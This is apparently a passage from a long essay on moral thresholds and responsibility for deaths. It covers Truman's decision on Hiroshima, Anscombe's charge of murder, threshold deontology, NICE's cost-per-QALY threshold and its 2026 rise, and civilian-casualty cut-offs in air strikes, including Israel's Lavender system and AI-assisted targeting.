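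Truman's own understanding of what he was approving is less certain. On 25 July he wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to aim at "soldiers and sailors" and "not women and children", and that the target would be purely military. Most scholars doubt that he believed this. Wellerstein argues in the document collection for his book *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman probably did, and that he may not have realised a second bomb would follow so soon. If Wellerstein is right, Truman did not know an important fact about what he was allowing. But he may be to blame for not knowing it, because Stimson had told him in an April memorandum that one bomb could destroy a whole city, so he had good reason to ask who lived in the target.

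By 10 August Truman knew much more. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, his secretary of commerce, Truman told the cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids". His order that day is good evidence that he could have given one earlier.

### Anscombe's charge of murder

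In 1956 the University of Oxford proposed to give Truman an honorary degree. According to *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* (Stuchlik, 2024), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed it because Truman had authorised the mass murder of Japanese civilians. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, Anscombe (1956) agrees that, given the demand for unconditional surrender, the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives. But she objects that for people to choose "to kill the innocent as a means to their ends is always murder". No value of k can represent this view, because no number of lives at stake would change her answer.

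Anscombe calls people innocent if they are neither fighting nor supplying fighters with the means to fight. She counts a farmer as innocent even if troops eat his wheat. She also distinguishes killing people as a means from killing them as a side effect. If someone attacks a munitions factory as carefully as possible, she does not call it murder, even if the attack is certain to kill some innocent people.

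By this test, the dam keeper may not be a murderer, since the villagers' deaths do nothing to save the city. Jim would be one, because killing the captive is the means of freeing the others. But Anscombe adds that deaths caused as a side effect are also murder if the person who causes them is unscrupulous about them. As an example, she cites a correspondent in Holland who wrote to her that the English had bombed the dykes of Zeeland and drowned hundreds of people to trap some fleeing German soldiers. Anscombe thought the writer had a point.

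Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, doubts that the bomber of a munitions factory merely foresees the civilians' deaths. Even if the line between intending and foreseeing is that unclear, the plans for the atomic bomb make it hard to argue that Truman merely foresaw the deaths in Hiroshima. A defender could say that American officials wanted to shock Japan's leaders, and that the shock would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had somehow survived. But the officials meant to cause that shock by destroying a city full of people. In June 1945 the committee advising Truman on the bomb recommended hitting a war plant with houses around it, and Groves wanted a city big enough to contain the whole area of damage.

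Anscombe also ridicules the speech in which an Oxford colleague defended the degree. In her retelling, he said that Truman had not made the bombs by himself or decided without consulting anybody, and that nobody could hold a man responsible just because "his is the signature at the foot of the order". This is the excuse of many hands that Thompson later rejected. Truman may not even have signed an order. Wellerstein quotes Groves denying that Truman ever wrote a formal paper ordering the attack. This does little to excuse Truman, since he could have stopped the attack with a word.

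### Consequences the agent did not foresee

Two years later, in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Anscombe introduced the word "consequentialism" and made a second charge. If the badness of an act depends only on the results the agent expected, then someone who does a disgraceful thing can escape blame for its actual results by arguing that he did not foresee them. She held that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad acts, foreseen or not, but not for the bad consequences of their good acts.

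The estimated death toll could change whether an agent would have approved the bombing of Hiroshima. Groves told Freed that before the attack "we had no basic concept of the damage". Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who advised Stimson's committee, later recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, had expected about 20,000 deaths. If the officials believed that figure and compared it with 427,000 deaths in an invasion, even an agent with k = 20 would have approved. With 200,000 deaths from the bombs, an agent with k = 3 would have refused. On Anscombe's view, Truman is responsible for all the deaths, because murder is still murder when it kills more people than the murderer expected.

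A consequentialist can reply that the excuse covers only honest mistakes. An official who did not try to find out how many people a bomb would kill is to blame for his ignorance, as John was when he threw away the treadmill's booklet. This answers much of the charge, but it makes blame depend on the quality of the forecast rather than on the deaths. Anscombe's own rule also gives some people an easy excuse. If Jim refuses to shoot because shooting would be murder, then under her rule he is not responsible for the other nineteen deaths, although he foresaw them all.

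### Prohibitions that give way

Many people who accept most of what Anscombe says about murder still think the number of lives at stake sometimes matters. In "War and Massacre" (1972), Thomas Nagel defended a strict prohibition on attacking the innocent, but conceded that a person might be unable to keep to it if the alternative were terrible enough. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended a similar position about torture in 1989 and called himself a threshold deontologist. Larry Alexander, a critic of this view, explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* that it still forbids killing an innocent person to save two or three others, but that killing one to save enough people may be permissible or even mandatory.

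A threshold of this kind differs from a high exchange ratio, although the two look the same when the agent would kill only one person. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives. If only consequences matter above it, the agent then behaves like a pure optimiser, with k = 1. An agent with k = 1,000 instead requires another thousand lives to be saved for each further person it kills.

| Choice | Pure optimiser (k = 1) | Fixed threshold of 1,000, then k = 1 | k = 1,000 throughout |
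|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 1 to save 900 | Yes | No | No |
| Kill 1 to save 1,100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kill 900 to save 1,100 | Yes | Yes | No |

The political theorist Michael Walzer states his threshold without numbers. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that a state may attack civilians only in a "supreme emergency", when a danger is both imminent and exceptionally horrifying. He thinks Britain faced one early in the Second World War, when bombing German cities seemed the only way to prevent a Nazi victory. By 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were also fighting Germany, and he thinks the bombing was no longer justified, although most of it came later.

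In Walzer's account, Britain had no good estimate of whether the bombing would work. It committed a definite crime for a chance of averting an evil that he calls immeasurable. Arendt had used a similar idea for the opposite purpose, to forbid gambling with a risk too large to calculate. Their positions are consistent, because Britain was trying to avert an immeasurable evil, while the Vietnam planners Arendt wrote about were risking one.

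Walzer denies that the United States faced a supreme emergency in 1945. Japan was close to defeat, and its government did not threaten the world as Hitler's had. He thinks the Americans needed an invasion or a bomb only because they insisted on unconditional surrender, and that they owed the Japanese an attempt at negotiation first. His argument does not depend on how many soldiers would have died. An optimiser's choice could depend on whether 40,000 or 200,000 Americans would die, but Walzer does not think either loss would amount to a supreme emergency.

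### Just below and just above the line

Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If killing one person to save 1,000 is right, it is hard to see why killing one to save 999 should be murder. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore's reply in a volume edited by Heidi Hurd, summarises the objection as the claim that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", and that deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples.

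A fixed threshold also has strange implications. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and terrorists will kill 999 hostages unless an official kills one innocent bystander. The official must refuse. If one more person walks into the building and becomes a hostage, he may kill the bystander, so an official who wanted to save the hostages would have a reason to send someone in. The table also shows that an agent with a fixed threshold lets 900 people die when it could save them by killing one, but kills 900 when 1,100 are at risk, for a net gain of only 200 lives.

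One reply is that the threshold is vague. Nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap, but three grains are not a heap and a million are. In the same way, one might be sure that killing one person to save three is wrong and that killing one to save a million is right, without believing that the answer changes at an exact number. Anscombe says something similar about the line between combatants and the innocent. It may be hard to say exactly where the line is, but some things are plainly on one side of it. Her reply also works for thresholds, although she would not have wanted it used that way.

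Although vagueness explains why nobody can name the right number, Alexander could still object that it doesn't explain why a prohibition should weaken at all. The simplest answer is that a prohibition on killing is a very strong reason but not an infinitely strong one, so a strong enough opposing reason can outweigh it. Threshold deontologists who give this answer can offer a reason for the threshold, but they move closer to people who simply weigh every consideration against every other.

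A vague threshold does not help an official much either. He still has to decide what to do when 999 hostages are at stake, and a government that sets legal limits on civilian harm in advance may have to specify a number. That number will be partly arbitrary, like a voting age of 18.

The other reply is a sliding scale, on which the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. Saving a few lives might be enough to justify breaking an innocent person's arm, but killing that person might require saving thousands. Killing two people would require saving even more. The agent with k = 1,000 uses a simple sliding scale, so it refuses to kill 900 people to save 1,100. A steeper scale could make each further killing harder to justify than the one before.

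The sliding scale does not remove the case of the newcomer, since one extra hostage can still change the decision. But a pure optimiser has the same problem, because it will kill 100 people to save 101 others but not to save 100. This seems less strange because the two options are nearly equal in value at that point, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. An agent with k = 1,000 can defend its own boundary in the same way, if it really considers each killing as bad as a thousand other deaths. An agent with a fixed threshold cannot, because it treats a killing as incomparably worse than other deaths when 999 lives are at stake and as equal to any other death when 1,001 are.

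So I would not accept Alexander's objection against every threshold.

 It counts heavily against a fixed number at which the prohibition vanishes, and much less against a scale.

### Who answers for the number

Suppose a government adopts k = 1,000, and a bereaved family asks why it did not choose 500. An official cannot reply that the arithmetic required 1,000, because it did not. An optimiser seems to have that excuse, but it is not a good one, because k = 1 is also a choice, though people rarely state it.

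The official should have a good deal to tell the family about why the threshold is in the hundreds or thousands rather than at 1 or a million, even if he cannot explain the last digit. The arbitrariness of that digit might seem to make him less answerable, because on Smith's account an agent is answerable for what reflects its judgment about reasons, and there may be no reason to prefer 1,000 to 1,001. He can also explain when he chose the number. If he fixed it before he knew the facts of a case, he could not have adjusted it to reach the answer he wanted, as he could have afterwards.

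Truman seems to have had no numerical threshold in mind before Hiroshima. He halted the bombing after two cities without using a formula to decide when to stop. Anyone could ask him why a third city was too many if the second was not. His remark about the children is at least a partial answer, though it applies equally to Nagasaki.

### Dirty hands

A pure optimiser counts an act's harm when calculating its expected value, so if the sum still favours the act, the optimiser has nothing to regret except that the options were so bad. Walzer thinks this leaves something out. In "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973), he imagines a politician who must decide whether to have a captured rebel leader tortured. The rebel knows, or probably knows, where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings across the city, set to go off within a day. The politician believes that torture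 is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings.

Walzer thinks a politician in this position may have done the right thing and still be guilty. A good politician will feel that guilt and admit it, and one who felt none would be a worse person to trust with the decision. By the same reasoning, the widow of the captive whom Jim shoots can agree that Jim acted rightly and still hold that he wronged her husband, and Jim should not tell her she is mistaken.

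Many philosophers find the idea of dirty hands incoherent. If a politician did what he ought to have done, they say, he has nothing to be guilty about and feels regret or horror instead. A utilitarian can add that guilt is useful, because politicians who feel it will not order torture lightly. Walzer answers that the feeling would not be useful unless the politician believed he really was guilty. That is true, but the belief could still be false. The better argument for dirty hands is that the victim's claim does not disappear when something outweighs it. A person who breaks a promise to save a life still owes the other party an explanation and perhaps some compensation.

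Walzer also asks what should happen to people with dirty hands. In Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, revolutionaries who kill an official accept execution as their punishment. Nobody executes presidents for wartime decisions, so Walzer looks for milder forms of censure. After the war, Britain denied Arthur Harris, who had led the bombing of German cities, the seat in the House of Lords that it gave other top commanders. Walzer sees some sense in withholding the honour, because doing so acknowledged that the bombing had broken a rule, but he thinks it unfair that Harris bore the dishonour for leaders who had approved his campaign. Oxford, by contrast, honoured Truman with his degree, and Anscombe thought that people who praise a bad action share in its guilt.

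Truman defended the bombing for the rest of his life, but in notes for a speech in December 1945, which Wellerstein reproduces, he called it "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" and described the bomb as a force for the "wholesale slaughter of human beings". He added that he and Stimson had weighed the decision prayerfully, but that the president had to decide. That autumn, Oppenheimer had told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman later recalled answering that the blood was on his own hands, and that Oppenheimer should let him worry about it.

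## The NHS cost-effectiveness threshold

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is a public body that judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. It has had a published numerical threshold for this since 2004. When NICE recommends a medicine after an appraisal, the NHS in England must fund it, normally within three months. When NICE rejects a medicine, few patients will get it unless they pay for it themselves.

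### The price of a healthy year

NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. The fractions come from surveys that ask the public how good or bad different states of health would be. Suppose patients with a certain cancer live for two years at a quality of 0.5 on current treatment, or 1 QALY. On a new drug they would live for three years at 0.6, or 1.8 QALYs. If the drug costs £20,000 more per patient, the NHS would be paying that for an extra 0.8 of a QALY, which is £25,000 per QALY.

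A committee then compares this price with the threshold, which until 2026 was £20,000 to £30,000. NICE (2025) explains that a medicine should typically produce one extra QALY for no more than that. The committee also hears from patients, carers and doctors. NICE lets it accept higher prices for treatments of the most severe diseases, and for ultra-rare diseases the range is £100,000 to £300,000.

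The QALY contains a moral choice. Ten more years for someone in full health count as 10 QALYs, but ten more years for someone whose disability puts their quality of life at 0.6 count as 6. The philosopher John Harris objected in 1987 that this makes people suffer twice, first from the disability and then from the lower value that others put on saving them. NICE can reply that it appraises treatments for whole groups and never ranks one patient against another. This only partly answers him, because a drug that prolongs life with a lasting disability will still look like worse value.

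### Patients nobody can name

A recommendation brings no new money, so the NHS has to take the money for the drug from elsewhere in its budget. One hospital may leave a nursing post empty, and another may let its waiting list for scans grow. If a woman's cancer then goes undetected for three more months and she dies, no doctor can say that funding the new drug caused her death, since she might have died anyway. Unlike the widow of the captive whom Jim shoots, who knows whom to resent, this woman's family will probably never learn that anyone made a decision that affected her care.

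In its manual, NICE tells committees to consider the patients whose care a new technology may displace. But Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that the range of £20,000 to £30,000 did not come from evidence about these patients. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) says that NICE had no explicit threshold when it opened in 1999. The range it adopted in 2004 was a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access, and reflected what its committees had already been accepting.

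Claxton, Rice and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, tried to calculate what the NHS gives up. They compared England's primary care trusts, the local bodies that then held most of its budget. They estimated how a trust's spending on each of 23 areas of care changed when its total budget rose or fell, and then how spending in an area affected deaths from the diseases concerned. Because places with sicker people get more money, they used statistical techniques to separate the effect of spending from the effect of need. Finally, they converted deaths into years of life and added effects on quality of life. Their central estimate was £12,936 per QALY, based on spending in 2008 and deaths in 2008–10.

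If that is right, for every QALY that patients gain from a drug costing £30,000 per QALY, other patients lose about 2.3. The table repeats the calculation for other prices. Its last column uses £15,000 per QALY, the figure that the health department applies in its impact assessments, according to *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, a 2026 critique of estimates like these.

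| Price of a QALY from the new drug | QALYs lost elsewhere at £12,936 each | QALYs lost elsewhere at £15,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| £25,000 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| £30,000 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| £35,000 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The exchange ratio *k* can apply to QALYs as well as deaths. A pure optimiser would pay for the drug only if it produced at least one QALY for each one lost. A committee that pays £30,000 per QALY accepts a gain of 0.43 QALYs for each one lost, so its *k* is below 1. A threshold deontologist would want *k* to be above 1.

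Estimates of displaced health can be mistaken for counts of patients. In 2014–15 the government spent £280 million on the Cancer Drugs Fund, a separate budget for cancer drugs that the NHS did not routinely provide. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that other patients lost 21,645 QALYs as a result, a figure that equals £280 million divided by £12,936. Nobody identified these patients or measured their losses, so the figure is only as accurate as the estimate of £12,936 per QALY.

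### What critics say about the estimate

The Office of Health Economics, which receives money from the pharmaceutical industry's trade association and where one of Claxton's co-authors worked, published the main early critique. In *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81*, Barnsley, Karlsberg-Schaffer and Sussex call the study an excellent attempt at a difficult question but argue against lowering the threshold to £12,936. OHE (2015) says the team had to rely on many strong assumptions because data were severely lacking. For example, the team inferred effects on quality of life largely from effects on mortality, which is a poor measure of what spending achieves in mental health care.

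Another objection is that the estimate describes the average effect of past changes in spending, and patients will lose less than this if managers anticipate a new cost and cut their least useful services. This is possible, but managers would have to know which services those are, and economists have assessed far fewer services than medicines. Later studies by the same research group mostly gave lower figures, from about £6,000 to £13,000 per QALY, which would mean larger losses. The ratio of 2.3 is therefore uncertain. But for a drug at £30,000 per QALY to do no net harm to health, extra NHS spending would have to produce less than half as much health as the study found.

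NICE could not choose a threshold from the estimate alone, even if the estimate were perfect. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues argue that a threshold based on displaced health is the only valid one if the main purpose of the NHS is to improve the population's health. That condition is a value judgement, like the dam keeper's decision to trade deaths one for one. Someone could reject it because they think the sickest patients have a stronger claim or want the NHS to support the drug industry. They would still need the estimate to find out how much health the population would lose under their preference.

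### The rise to £25,000–£35,000

On 1 December 2025 the government announced that it would raise the range to £25,000–£35,000, as part of a deal with the United States. President Trump had threatened tariffs of up to 100% on imported medicines. In return for higher British spending on new medicines, the United States agreed to charge no tariffs on British pharmaceutical exports for at least three years.

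Only NICE's board had the legal power to change the threshold, and it had to justify any change by its effects on health and social care. The government therefore gave itself this power through regulations that went before Parliament on 3 March 2026. The new method of evaluation took effect on 31 March, according to the UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026). Ministers are still not allowed to tell NICE which treatments to recommend.

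The health department gave mainly economic reasons. It wanted to improve the commercial environment for drug companies and said that industrial policy, growth and investment were matters for elected ministers. It also argued that no government had updated the threshold since NICE began, and that patients would get more new medicines. NICE soon approved two cancer drugs under the new range. The government's announcement quotes Cathy Hampshire, who has a rare cancer and "was literally dancing around the room" when she heard about one of the approvals.

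The government has not published an estimate of what other patients will lose. Its assessment of the regulations gave no figures for costs or benefits, on the grounds that any effects would come from using the power, not from having it. After ministers decided to use it, a member of Parliament asked when the department would publish an assessment of the new threshold. The health minister Zubir Ahmed replied that there were no plans to publish one because the information was commercially sensitive (Ahmed (2026), in *Drugs*).

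NICE expects the change to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. It already recommends 91% of those it evaluates, about 70 a year. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that every £1 billion a year of extra spending on new medicines could lead to about 4,500 more deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs. That implies one QALY lost for about every £8,300 spent. At Claxton's earlier figure, the loss would be about 77,000 QALYs.

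The largest estimate covers the whole deal, which also reduces the rebates that companies pay to the NHS and commits the government to doubling the share of national income it spends on new medicines. Cross, Claxton and Hill calculate that, unless the government provides extra money, the deal will take about £45 billion from other care by 2036 and could cause 229,000 deaths (summarised in BMJ Group, 2026). According to the 2026 critique, this estimate gives no value to the health that the new medicines will bring, and the same method would attribute 110,000–130,000 deaths to recent pay rises for hospital doctors. The comparison shows that the method easily produces alarming totals, but it does not show that pay rises or drug prices displace no care. A fair estimate would subtract the health gained from the health lost, but the government has published neither figure.

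### Who answers for a refusal

Suppose a committee finds that a drug costs £33,000 per QALY. It would probably have refused the drug under the old range, but may well approve it under the new one. NICE treated the threshold as decisive in such cases. When a committee was about to refuse a drug that might pass under the new range, NICE paused the appraisal until the change took effect. But NICE does not routinely reopen old refusals, so two groups of patients with equally good drugs at the same price may get different decisions depending on when the drugs were appraised.

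The committee still has to use a good deal of judgement when it applies the threshold. In the cancer example, the drug gave each patient 0.8 of a QALY for £20,000. If the committee doubts that the benefit will last and puts it at 0.5, the drug costs £40,000 per QALY and fails, even though neither the threshold nor the drug's price has changed. Committees have also approved treatments above the range. Helen Dakin and colleagues found in 2015 that cost per QALY alone correctly predicted 82% of NICE's decisions, but that a treatment had an even chance of rejection only at about £40,000 per QALY.

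A patient who asks why she cannot have a drug may therefore need more than one answer. The committee should explain why it believed the drug would add half a QALY and why it made no exception for her disease. Since March 2026, it has been up to the health secretary to explain why £35,000 is the upper limit. The company should explain its price, which it could have lowered. Each can truthfully say that the refusal also depended on the others, but this doesn't excuse any of them from answering for their own part, as Thompson argued about officials.

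When asked why the threshold had not changed before, NICE says that no government had decided to change it. But for over twenty years only NICE's own board had the power to do so, and the board kept its range even after 2015, when the best available estimate suggested that using it lost more health than it gained. In its annual report, NICE (2026) says that government rightly determines health spending and that the thresholds are "the manifestation of that choice". This confuses the choice of budget with the choice of threshold. Parliament could double the health budget without changing the threshold, or raise the threshold without increasing the budget, in which case patients who need new drugs would gain at the expense of other patients.

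### Published reasons and the right to appeal

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, set out a standard for such decisions in 1997, writing first about American health insurers. They thought reasonable people would go on disagreeing about how much priority to give the sickest patients, or when many small benefits outweigh a large one, but that people who lose out might still accept a decision as legitimate if it came from a fair process. Under their standard, called accountability for reasonableness, decision makers must publish their reasons, and fair-minded people must be able to accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources. People must also be able to challenge a decision and get it revised, and someone must enforce these conditions.

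NICE's appraisals do fairly well by this standard. NICE publishes the committee's reasoning, and companies, patient groups and professional bodies that took part can appeal if they think the process was unfair or the conclusion unreasonable. Ministers did much worse when they changed the threshold. They published their reasons but withheld the assessment, and they removed NICE's duty to consult on changes that follow from their instructions. Of the 203 people and organisations that responded to the proposals, 76% opposed removing the duty, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026). The department replied that consulting on the threshold would undermine the principle that the elected government decides it.

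Whether tariffs are a relevant reason is harder to say. A patient waiting for a scan might reasonably reject the explanation that the money went on protecting drug exports. A minister could answer that exports support jobs and the tax revenue that pays for scans. AstraZeneca announced £300 million of British investment in April 2026 and credited the new pricing. Protecting exports could be a relevant reason if the gains eventually reach patients, but nobody can judge whether they will without figures that the government has kept private.

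The threshold would be attributable to the minister, in Watson's sense, even if he had set it in secret, because it would still express his judgement about whose health to give up. Publication mainly helps people find him and demand an answer. It can also increase his responsibility by changing what he knows. Once economists have told him publicly that a higher threshold may lose more QALYs than it gains, he can no longer plead ignorance if it does. Withholding the assessment from the public does not give him that excuse either, because his department has it.

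The right to appeal helps displaced patients least. A company knows when its drug has been rejected and can pay lawyers, but the woman whose scan came too late does not know she has anything to appeal against, so others have to object on behalf of patients like her. The UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that a House of Lords committee found the government's explanation of the regulations insufficient. In May, campaigners took the first step in a legal challenge to the deal, as they wrote in the New Statesman's *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (2026).

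## Civilian-death limits in air strikes and who answers for them

Armed forces also use thresholds when they bomb targets in towns. Planners estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, and an officer may approve the strike alone only if the estimate is within a limit that someone more senior has set. Unlike NICE's committees, which never learn whose care a new drug displaces, these officers know which house they are about to hit.

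### A legal rule without a number

International law restricts civilian deaths in air strikes through the rule of proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (quoted in Chatham House, 2018). Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol. But Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck find that the rule is also part of customary law, which binds states that have not ratified the treaty, and that it applies in civil wars too.

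Proportionality concerns civilian deaths that the attacker expects as a side effect, since other rules forbid attacks on civilians themselves. The attacker must weigh those deaths against a military gain, such as killing an enemy commander, but the treaty doesn't say how many deaths a given gain justifies. An optimiser could apply the rule only after somebody had told it how many civilian deaths killing the commander was worth. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, by people who have served in military operations, calls the judgement "highly subjective" because it compares unlike things that are both hard to measure.

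Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker knew or should have known beforehand. A strike may therefore be lawful even if it kills far more people than anyone expected. An attacker who did not bother to find out the likely harm cannot use ignorance as an excuse, because the test includes what they should have known.

Arai-Takahashi explains in *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* that a state can be responsible for an excessive attack. Convicting a person is harder, because the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires that the attacker knew the harm would be "clearly excessive". An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal magazine, points out that the protocol doesn't include the word "clearly". So an attack may break the law without making anyone a war criminal.

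### How planners estimate the deaths

The US military calls its method collateral damage estimation. *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, a 2009 Joint Staff briefing, reduces it to five questions. Can the planner positively identify the target? Are civilians within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many will the attack injure or kill? Is that number excessive, and does a more senior commander need to decide?

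Planners try to avoid having to estimate casualties. They draw a circle around the target to show how far the weapon's effects reach, then change the weapon, its fuse or its direction of approach until no civilian building is inside the circle. If that fails, they estimate casualties by multiplying the affected area by the population density and a casualty factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 square metres of an apartment block are inside the circle, and that the tables give five people per 100 square metres at night and two by day. With a casualty factor of 1, the estimate is 20 casualties at night and 8 by day. With a factor of 0.25, which the briefing illustrates for places further from the blast, the estimate is 5 at night and 2 by day.

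According to the briefing, casualty estimation "is not an exact science". The method leaves out weapons that malfunction, errors in delivery and civilians who happen to be passing. A single figure also doesn't show how the risk is spread. An estimate of 20 deaths could mean that 20 people are certainly in the building, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of 200. An officer who checked only whether the average was within the limit would treat these strikes alike, as a pure optimiser would.

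### What a cut-off of 30 settled

Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, reported that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to authorise any strike expected to cause more than 30 civilian casualties. Marc Garlasco, a former defense intelligence analyst, says in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* that a strike on Saddam Hussein could kill up to 29 people without difficulty, but at 30 the planners had to ask Rumsfeld or President Bush. The military calls such a limit a non-combatant casualty cut-off value.

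The cut-off determined who had to decide on a strike. It rarely stopped strikes on important targets, because officials almost always approved them, according to a book by Andrew Cockburn cited by Business Insider. A strike below the cut-off could still be disproportionate. Twenty-five civilian deaths would be below it whether the target was Saddam Hussein or one of his drivers, though far fewer deaths would be excessive for the driver. The cut-off counted only the deaths a strike would cause, so it differed from the exchange ratio *k*, which compares the deaths an act causes with those it avoids. It also didn't limit total deaths. A hundred strikes with estimates of 29 deaths each could kill 2,900 people without any of them needing Rumsfeld's approval.

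US officials chose very different limits to suit each war, under the same law, which did not supply any of the figures. In Afghanistan, the president or defense secretary had to approve any pre-planned strike by the NATO-led force that planners expected to cause even one civilian casualty, according to McNeal's *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*. In the war against Islamic State, officers could accept up to ten civilian casualties in some areas, depending on the time, the place and the value of the target, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016).

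Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. The Pentagon still teaches the method for estimating casualties, and a Joint Staff course syllabus for August 2026 includes a worksheet for it. Without a cut-off, commanders must still decide how many deaths are too many, but they can decide case by case. This gives them more room to fit the answer to the target and leaves others with no stated figure to question.

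Even a well-chosen cut-off applies to only part of the harm. McNeal reports that when US operations harmed civilians, the cause was a failure to identify the target correctly in 70% of cases and a weapon malfunction in 22%. In only 8% had someone knowingly accepted the harm to gain a military advantage. If those proportions are typical, most of the responsibility for civilian deaths lies with the people who choose and check targets.

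### The Israeli limits of October 2023

On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killing up to 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, Israel's military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each air strike. The targets now included the lowest-ranking fighters, whom the air force could bomb at home among their families. The New York Times revealed the order fourteen months later in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), an investigation based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

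| Period | Civilians an officer could put at risk in a strike |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often 0, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| From 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 |
| From 5 November 2023 | Up to 10 without special permission, if the target was a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |

Senior commanders accepted much greater risk to civilians when targeting a few Hamas leaders, knowingly approving strikes that each endangered more than 100 civilians. The monitoring group Airwars estimates that one of these strikes, against Ibrahim Biari, killed at least 125 other people.

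In an order of 8 October, the army also limited the number of civilians its strikes could endanger to 500 a day, a total that 25 strikes at the per-strike maximum would reach. Military officials called the daily limit a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the newspaper that officers might treat it as a quota. The army removed it two days later and kept the limit per strike, so officers could approve any number of strikes they thought lawful.

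+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reported similar limits in April 2024, before the newspaper did. Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to the magazine, and according to Dawn's summary, two of them said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. The newspaper's account is stronger evidence for the limits because its reporters verified the orders with officers who knew what they contained.

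### A list made by scoring people

Lavender, the system +972 named its report after, scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks it probably uses a technique called positive unlabelled learning. The army gives the program data about people it already suspects, and the program looks for others who resemble them. Suspicious features may include being in a chat group with a suspect or changing phones often. Officers reportedly set a second threshold, the score above which someone becomes a target. Lowering it adds fighters the army would otherwise miss, but also more civilians who resemble them.

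According to +972's sources, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and for a time officers could adopt its lists without checking them thoroughly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports the magazine's claims that human review was often a "rubber stamp" that took as little as 20 seconds, and that about 10% of the people were marked by mistake.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said the system was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the IDF did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It also said that analysts had to check each target independently and that commanders assessed each strike individually. But Human Rights Watch describes a February 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which is hard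 to reconcile with the denial about prediction.

Both accounts of how units checked Lavender's targets may be partly right. Kingsley found that some units confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that other units required only that Lavender had listed him. The army replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot determine how common the practice was without access to the systems.

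### After the first months

By late January 2024, officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes that would endanger more than ten civilians, except those against the most senior commanders. The rules were still far looser than before the war. By December 2024 the army had dismissed two officers for their part in the air campaign, after a drone strike killed foreign aid workers. A panel was examining hundreds of other strikes, but nobody had faced charges.

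Machine-assisted targeting spread further in 2026, when the United States went to war with Iran. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that tools including Anthropic's Claude sifted intelligence and flagged possible targets for commanders. In February a US strike hit an elementary school and killed at least 168 children, according to Iranian state media. Members of Congress asked whether AI was partly at fault. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) says that most accounts attribute the strike to human error.

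Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. This describes who gives final approval, but not how much that person knows. Hehir writes that when journalists and others pressed the department about strikes in Iraq in 2024, it answered that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Without a record that an officer used a program, nobody can find out whether the officer relied on it too heavily.

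### The limit, the list and the approval

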